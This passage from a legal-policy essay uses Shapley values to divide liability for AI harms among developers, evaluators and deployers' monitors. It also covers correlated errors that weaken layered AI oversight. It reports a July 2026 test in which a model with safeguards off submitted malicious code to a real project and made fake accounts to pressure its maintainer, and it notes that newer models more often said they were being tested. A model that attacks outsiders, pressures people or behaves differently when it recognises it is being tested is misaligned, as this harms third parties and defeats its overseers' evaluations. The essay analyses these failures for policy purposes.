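If both are careless, they have added 18 to the expected harm. How much of that is due to A depends on the order in which the court counts them. If it counts A first, A's carelessness raises the added harm from 0 to 8. If it counts A second, after B, it rises from 2 to 18, an increase of 16. The Shapley value is the average of the two:

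A's share = (8 + 16) / 2 = 12

B's share = (2 + 10) / 2 = 6

The shares add up to 18. Each reviewer's but-for contribution is larger than its share, at 16 for A and 10 for B. These contributions total 26, so a court that used them as shares would charge for some of the harm twice.

These are expected amounts, calculated before anyone knows whether the error gets through. After a loss, the court has to divide the actual loss of 100. When both reviewers are careless, the loss happens 20% of the time, so A must pay 60 per loss for its expected payment to be 12, and B must pay 30. Victims do not recover the remaining 10, because one in ten of these losses would have happened even if both reviewers had been careful. A court that ignored this and divided the full 100 in the same ratio would charge A about 67 and B about 33.

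More layers mean more cases to consider. Suppose the deployer also runs a monitor that misses the error half the time when it is on and always when the deployer switches it off. If all three parties are careless, they add 19 to the expected harm. Averaging the harm each party adds over the six orders in which they could become careless gives the developer a share of about 9.3, and the evaluator and the deployer about 4.8 each. The last two shares are equal because carelessness by either party doubles the chance of a miss. With five parties, the court would need the expected harm in 32 situations and would average over 120 orders.

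Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value to other tests of causation partly because it satisfies a set of reasonable principles for dividing a total. But they note that earlier work found it may not give the right incentives when parties act in sequence, as AI reviewers usually do. Acting in sequence causes no problem in the two-reviewer example. If careful checking costs A 5 and B 1, B will check even after seeing that A was careless, because it would otherwise owe 6. A would then owe 8 for being careless alone, so it prefers to spend 5 on careful checking.

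The greater difficulty is finding the numbers. No court could say how often a careless auditor would have missed a particular fraud. AI reviews may be easier to measure, since an expert can plant errors in a test system and count how many a monitor catches at different settings. This test would work less well for the judgement of an evaluator's staff. Lando and Schweizer explain that when the parties cannot show how to divide a loss, US law tends to treat each as having caused all of it. Reviewers that keep good records would therefore have the most to gain from this calculation.

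### What immunity does to the shares

The table applies several liability rules to the same loss of 100 when the developer (A) and the evaluator (B) have both been careless.

| Rule | Developer pays | Evaluator pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay their Shapley shares | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Evaluator immune, developer covers its share | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Evaluator immune, court still assigns it a share | 60 | 0 | 40 |
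| Evaluator immune, developer has a safe harbour | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Developer strictly liable, evaluator not liable | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the developer can blame the evaluator. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays for both shares of the fault, and the FRONTIER Act's immunity would probably prevent it from seeking contribution from the evaluator. In a state with proportionate liability, a jury might assign a third of the combined fault to the evaluator, and the victim could not recover that share because nobody can sue the evaluator. Lawyers disagree about how the 1995 Act handles the same problem, and the FRONTIER Act does not address it. Adding a provision that bars courts from assigning fault to an immune verifier would protect victims without exposing the verifier to lawsuits.

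In the fourth row, certification frees the developer from liability and the certifier is immune too. Neither would then have a liability-based reason to check, and victims would bear the entire loss. A safe harbour for developers is easier to defend if the certifier can be sued for careless work and has enough insurance to pay.

The last row, which resembles the EU directive, gives the developer the strongest incentive. A developer that expects to pay for every loss will want a competent evaluator, since each error the evaluator catches saves the developer money. It could then use its contract to make the evaluator pay something for careless work. This argument for making one party responsible fits AI better than auditing because the developer can usually pay.

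### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that A and B miss errors independently. That is unlikely if both use similar AI models to look for errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

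Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Both studies tested older models than those now in use. They measured mistakes on test questions, so they do not show how likely two safety reviewers are to miss the same flaw. But they are good evidence that a court should not assume the reviewers' errors are independent.

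Suppose the reviewers' misses overlap completely, so that the reviewer with the higher miss rate misses everything the other one misses. The chance that both miss is then the lower of their two miss rates. The middle column of the table shows the average of this case and the independent one.

| | Independent misses | Halfway | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if both are careful | 2 | 6 | 10 |
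| Harm added if only A is careless | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Harm added if only B is careless | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Harm added if both are careless | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| A's Shapley share if both are careless | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| B's Shapley share if both are careless | 6 | 8 | 10 |

With complete overlap, B's check adds nothing when A is careful, because B never catches anything that A misses, so B can stop checking and owe nothing. Complete overlap also raises the expected harm when both reviewers are careful from 2 to 10, and nobody is liable for that harm under a negligence rule.

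Overlap also helps a careless reviewer defend itself after a loss. The reviewer can argue that its own check would have missed the error even if it had been careful. Arguing that the other reviewer would have missed the error anyway doesn't help, because one catch would have been enough. Lando and Schweizer describe a cricket ground whose owner built a nine-foot wall but should have built a ten-foot one. If a ball flies over at more than ten feet and hurts someone, the owner is not liable under the usual test, because a proper wall would not have stopped it.

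Suppose A was careless, B was careful and both missed the error. If their misses are independent, the expected harm was 10 and would have been 2 had A been careful, so there is an 80% chance that a careful check by A would have prevented the loss. If their misses overlap completely, the figures are 20 and 10, and the chance is 50%. A US plaintiff normally has to show that negligence was more likely than not the cause, so the victim wins in the first case, but A pays nothing in the second. A careful reviewer's failure to catch the error is evidence that it was hard to find, and that evidence is stronger the more alike the reviewers are.

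The law could treat the choice of checking method as part of the reviewer's duty of care. An evaluator that knowingly used the same model as the developer's monitor, when it could have used a different one, would then be at fault for the extra harm the overlap caused. In the table, that extra harm is as much as 8, the difference between 2 and 10. But if a change by either reviewer would have avoided the overlap, each can say that the other should have made it.

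Giving this duty to the outside evaluator in advance would be clearer, because the evaluator usually arrives second and can ask what the developer has already used. Documented cross-review should also be required, as it is for joint auditors under French law, because a reviewer can reduce the overlap only if it knows how the other worked. This is an inference from auditing, though, and an evaluator that studies the developer's methods too closely might adopt its assumptions.

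### Why an AI monitor cannot bear its own share

An automated monitor may be the layer that failed, but it has no assets to pay damages, and liability cannot make it more careful. If B in the example were a software monitor and the court assigned B's share to the software, victims would lose another 30 of every 100. The developer would then have a reason to replace human reviewers with monitors just to reduce its own liability.

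The monitor's share of the blame should therefore fall on the party that runs it. That party chooses the monitor, how suspicious an action must be to trigger an alarm, and who responds. It can also test the monitor by planting errors and counting how many it catches. Any carelessness attributed to the monitor lies in one of that party's decisions, such as setting the threshold too high because false alarms annoyed customers.

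If the developer runs both A and B, it is responsible for the full 18 that carelessness at both layers adds, and it has no other party to free-ride on.

If a deployer runs a monitor that another company supplied, the victim should still be able to collect from the deployer, which can then pursue the supplier if the monitor was defective. Under the EU directive, an individual might also be able to sue the supplier directly if the monitor was a component of the product. The supplier may deserve most of the blame if it exaggerated how much the monitor would catch, but the deployer is better placed than the victim to prove that.

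### The July 2026 testing incident

An evaluator can also cause harm while testing a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, describes an incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In July 2026 it was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and had its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted.

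Without harm, there are no damages to divide. But suppose the malicious code had cost the project's users $1 million. The users could argue that the institute should have kept the model away from real targets, and that Anthropic had built a model that attacked strangers, conduct that Anthropic later called "a severe form of dishonesty".

These safeguards are substitutes, because harm occurs only if the model attacks and nothing contains it. To see how a court might divide the loss, suppose a carefully trained model attacks an outsider in 5% of tests and a carelessly trained one in 20%. Suppose also that 2% of attacks reach a real target when the test is carefully contained, and that all of them do when it has an open internet connection.

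| Who is careless | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% | $1,000 | $0 |
| Only the developer | 0.4% | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Only the evaluator | 5% | $50,000 | $49,000 |
| Both | 20% | $200,000 | $199,000 |

The Shapley value assigns $76,500 to the developer and $122,500 to the evaluator, or about 38% and 62%. The evaluator pays more because good containment would have stopped nearly every attack, whatever the model tried to do. The developer's share should be larger when the model is on general release, since there is no test environment to contain it.

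It is not clear that either party was careless in the real incident. Some tests need internet access to be realistic, and evaluators often need safeguards off to find out what a model can do. Tests are meant to discover dangerous behaviour, so a model's bad behaviour in a test does not prove that its developer was negligent. Much would depend on what the developer and evaluator had told each other. A developer that knows a model tends to attack real targets should bear more of the loss if it does not warn the evaluator. If it does warn the evaluator, and the evaluator still leaves the internet connection open, the evaluator should bear more.

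Later experiments affect what will count as reasonable care from now on. The institute replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. An evaluator that now relied only on such an instruction to protect outsiders would find it hard to defend that choice as reasonable. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. A developer might cite the lower rate as proof of better training, and a claimant could reply that the models had recognized the test.

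The institute is part of the British government, so people in other countries may not be able to sue it in their own courts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier's immunity covers only catastrophic risks, so the verifier could apparently be liable for a $1 million testing accident but not for a $2 billion one. An agreement made before the test could avoid some of these disputes by stating who must contain the model, who watches it while it runs and who compensates outsiders.

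### Small evaluators and very large losses

A good reason to treat catastrophes differently is that a small evaluator could never pay for one. Suppose an evaluator has $20 million and misses a flaw that causes a $2 billion loss. It goes bankrupt whether it owes the whole loss or any share above 1%. Making it liable for more than 1% therefore doesn't make it more careful, as with an auditor of limited wealth.

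Suppose a more thorough assessment would cost the evaluator $1 million and reduce the chance of the catastrophe by one percentage point. It would prevent an expected loss of $20 million, so it is worth doing. But the evaluator has only $20 million to lose, so the assessment would reduce its own expected loss by just $200,000. The evaluator would therefore skip it under either liability rule.

The developer has a better incentive if it can pay the damages. Under strict liability, a thorough evaluation would save it the full $20 million, so it would pay an extra $1 million for one. It would still have to check that the evaluation was thorough. A catastrophe far larger than the developer's wealth would weaken its incentive too, and no division of damages between the two could then solve the problem.

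Licence revocation can work better than damages because it does not require a catastrophe. Suppose the evaluator's licence is worth $30 million in future profits, and the thorough assessment would cut by five percentage points the chance that someone later finds a serious flaw in a model the evaluator approved. The assessment would then save the evaluator an expected $1.5 million, which is more than it costs. Like a fine on a French co-auditor, this penalty does not shrink when another reviewer missed the same flaw.

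A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could protect its licence by reporting every weakness it could think of, along with a remedy for each. The developer would then find it harder to identify the warnings that mattered. Auditors become more cautious when their legal risk increases, and verifiers may do the same, although nobody has yet measured how they respond.

The main argument for immunity is that without it there would be too few evaluators, because few sensible firms would risk everything they own on each assessment for an ordinary fee. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent AI verification, welcomes the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. The best evidence that liability could cause such a shortage comes from outside AI, such as the resignations after the Kangmei judgment. This evidence is weaker for evaluators, who could charge more for taking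 the risk.

Complete immunity goes further than this argument requires. If an evaluator had a 1% chance of owing damages on each assessment, capped at $20 million, its expected liability would be at most $200,000 per assessment. A developer that has spent $10 billion on AI in three years could easily pay that as part of the fee. A cap matched to compulsory insurance would keep evaluators solvent while still holding them liable for some damages. Capped liability alone would not make the thorough assessment worthwhile in the example, so it would have to supplement the licence. Insurers would also have to be willing to cover a risk for which they have almost no past claims.

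Another way to avoid small evaluators is to have developers test one another. Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX's AI business, proposed in September 2026 that leading US and Chinese companies let rivals evaluate their models before release. These rivals could pay large damages and would have the right expertise. But a company might exaggerate a flaw to delay a competitor, or overlook one, hoping for the same favour in return. If the rivals' models tend to make the same mistakes, each extra review may also add less protection than an independent one would.
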